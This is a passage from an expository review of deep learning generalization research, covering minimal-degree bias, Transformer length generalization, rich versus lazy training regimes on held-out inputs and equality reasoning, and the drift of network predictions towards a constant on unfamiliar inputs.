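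Inputs with more than two possible values can break the rule. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, give an example in which the target is always 1 and the first input is always 1 during training, while every other input takes at least three values. The lowest-degree function that fits is the constant 1. But a random-feature model with activation $(1 + z)^2$ converges to

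$$\tfrac{2}{5}x_1 + \tfrac{3}{5} ,$$

which outputs 0.2 at $x_1 = -1$. A simulation with 15 inputs and 1,024 features came close to this limit.

The squares of the other inputs explain the difference. When those inputs are only 1 or −1, every square equals 1, so the squared terms in the features add up to a constant, and the model can produce a constant output with small weights. With three or more values, the squares vary, and the model has to cancel them to keep its output constant. Canceling them also removes most of the constant they supplied, so a constant output needs weights about as large as an output proportional to $x_1$ does, and the model uses some of each.

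The rule holds more widely if the random first-layer weights are very small. Pushkin and colleagues prove that, as the scale of these weights goes to zero, random-feature models with suitable polynomial activations converge to functions of the lowest possible degree for any real-valued inputs. With ordinary scaling, the rule also extends to inputs coded as equally spaced points on the complex unit circle, which generalize the two values 1 and −1. For integer inputs, some of their Transformer experiments follow the rule and others don't.

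Transformers can depart from the rule even with binary inputs. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained one to report whether all 20 bits of an input were 1. Half the training inputs were all 1s, and the rest had a single 0 among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits were always 1. In the test inputs, any 0 was among the last five bits.

The lowest-degree function ignores bits that never change, so it would answer "yes" every time and be right on half of the test inputs. The Transformer was right on all of them. Zhou and colleagues explain that a single attention layer can search the whole input for a 0, and that ignoring the last five positions would require an extra mechanism. They say this explanation doesn't apply to ordinary dense networks. The earlier digit-copying example was similar because a weight shared across positions let training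 on some digits determine how the model handled the others.

Zhou and colleagues propose that Transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits the data, in a language designed to match a Transformer's operations. Their Transformer generated its output one token at a time and could attend only backwards, whereas the one in Abbe and colleagues' main experiments could attend in both directions. Abbe and colleagues later found that restricting attention to earlier positions can weaken the preference for the lowest-degree solution in some cases, so these experiments don't contradict each other.

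Zhou and colleagues also tested how well Transformers handle inputs longer than those in training. In one task, the model had to determine whether a string contained an odd or even number of 1s while writing down its intermediate results. Only some runs generalized perfectly to 50 digits when the training strings had at most 30 digits, but all runs did when the training strings had up to 40. More varied training data can thus remove disagreement between runs even on inputs outside the range the data covers.

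### Held-out regions and unseen symbols

The lowest-degree experiments mostly compare architectures, while two studies from 2025 vary the training regime within one architecture. In the exclusive-or experiment in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, rich networks generalized to a held-out region and lazy ones did not. The inputs were two angles, each encoded as a cosine and a sine, and the correct answer depends only on the signs of the two sines. Angles of 45 and 135 degrees have the same sine, so a network that ignores cosines treats them alike, and training on one determines the answer at the other.

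The rich networks, with 100 hidden units, learned to ignore the cosines. An exact solution for a simpler linear network, which learned to output 1 only if both sines were positive, suggests how. Training changes that network's weights on the sines but leaves its weights on the cosines at their initial values. Small initial weights on the cosines therefore stay small and harmless, while large ones keep adding random influences to the hidden units.

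The same study embedded the angles in spaces with more dimensions and added noise in every direction. Rich networks tolerated this noise better than lazy ones, and their advantage grew with the number of dimensions. We would expect this if noise in off-data directions passes through the surviving initial weights.

In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) tested whether networks can learn what "same" means. Each input was a pair of symbols, each a random list of $d$ numbers, and the network had to classify the two as equal or not. Training used only $L$ different symbols, and every test pair used new ones.

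A network with four ReLU units can solve this task. Two units, with opposite signs, add the entries of both symbols, and their outputs count towards "same". The other two subtract one symbol's entries from the other's, and their outputs count towards "different". When the symbols are equal, the subtraction gives exactly zero, so the answer is always "same". When they differ, a large output weight on the second pair of units makes the answer "different" with high probability.

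Tong and Pehlevan found that rich networks learn weights with this structure. They derived an approximate formula for the accuracy on new symbols:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \Phi(z)\big), \qquad z = \sqrt{\frac{2L(L-1)}{13(\pi - 2)}}, \qquad L \ge 3,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. It gives about 91 percent for three training symbols and 97 percent for five, whatever the value of $d$. Simulations with six runs per setting agreed closely with it. For infinitely wide lazy networks, they proved only that a number of symbols proportional to $d^2$ is enough. In simulations, lazy networks did need many more symbols, and the number increased with $d$.

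Five symbols span so little of the input space that it is surprising they are enough. If each symbol is a vector of 64 numbers, a pair has 128, and pairs made from five symbols span at most 10 of those 128 dimensions. Under plain gradient descent, the first-layer weights keep their initial values in the other 118. Only about 8 percent of a new symbol's squared length lies in the span of the training symbols. The network can still classify a pair of new symbols if the learned part of its weights is large enough, relative to the unchanged part, for that 8 percent to determine the sign of the output.

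Richer networks also did better on two image tasks, one comparing random bit patterns and the other comparing shapes made of five squares. On a third task, judging whether two CIFAR-100 photographs were of the same class, moderately rich networks did best and the richest did worst. Tong and Pehlevan suggest that the richest network may have overfitted.

Both studies change the regime, not just the random draw of initial weights. They show that the regime affects which solution a network reaches, but they don't measure how much of any particular initial function $f_0$ remains after training. A lazy network could fail because part of $f_0$ remains or because the correction it learns generalizes badly. Repeating the experiments with antisymmetric initialization would help separate these causes by removing $f_0$.

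### Drifting towards a constant

Networks' predictions can also become more alike as inputs become less familiar. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues trained image and text models on eight datasets, with five runs for each, and tested them on altered inputs, such as noisy photographs and sketches of familiar objects. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a small model to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the small model could do this, the closer the networks' predictions came to a constant.

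The constant was usually close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, that prediction is the frequency of each label in the training data. In networks that predicted a mean and a variance, the predicted variance rose as the inputs became less familiar, so not all outputs drift towards zero.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift through the layers of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The hidden activations for unfamiliar inputs lay increasingly outside the main directions to which the later weight matrices respond, so the signal shrank from layer to layer until the biases dominated the output. When the researchers replaced a late layer's input with zeros, the remaining biases produced almost exactly the constant prediction.

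If this account is right, networks in the seed test should agree closely on such inputs, and their outputs should correlate little with the initial function $f_0$. The training labels would determine the output through the biases, rather than $f_0$. A lazy network is less likely to behave this way, because its weight matrices remain almost random and don't develop a few dominant directions.

The result need not conflict with the finding by Xu and colleagues that ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines. Most of the changes that Kang and colleagues made affect an image's content, whereas Xu and colleagues make an input larger while keeping its direction. When an input grows this way, the output of a ReLU network without biases grows in proportion, so it can't settle at a nonzero constant.

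The 100 BERT models are harder to reconcile with this drift because their answers diverged on unfamiliar sentences. This may be because those sentences were unfamiliar only in how they combined familiar features. "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" contain the same ordinary words, so they strongly activate any feature that detects word overlap. Heavy noise, by contrast, removes from an image the features that a classifier has learned to detect. If so, models that rely on different features would disagree when those features appear in a misleading combination and agree when they are absent. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

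Where the drift occurs, a developer can choose the training objective so that the constant is a safe answer. Kang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 to predict the reward for naming each of ten classes or declining to answer. A correct class earned 1, a wrong one −4, and declining 0. Naming any fixed class earns −3.5 on average, so a network that has drifted to the constant declines. As the images became less familiar, these networks declined more often, while ordinary classifiers almost never did. Kang and colleagues also found that adversarial inputs don't always produce the drift, so the method isn't reliable against an attacker.
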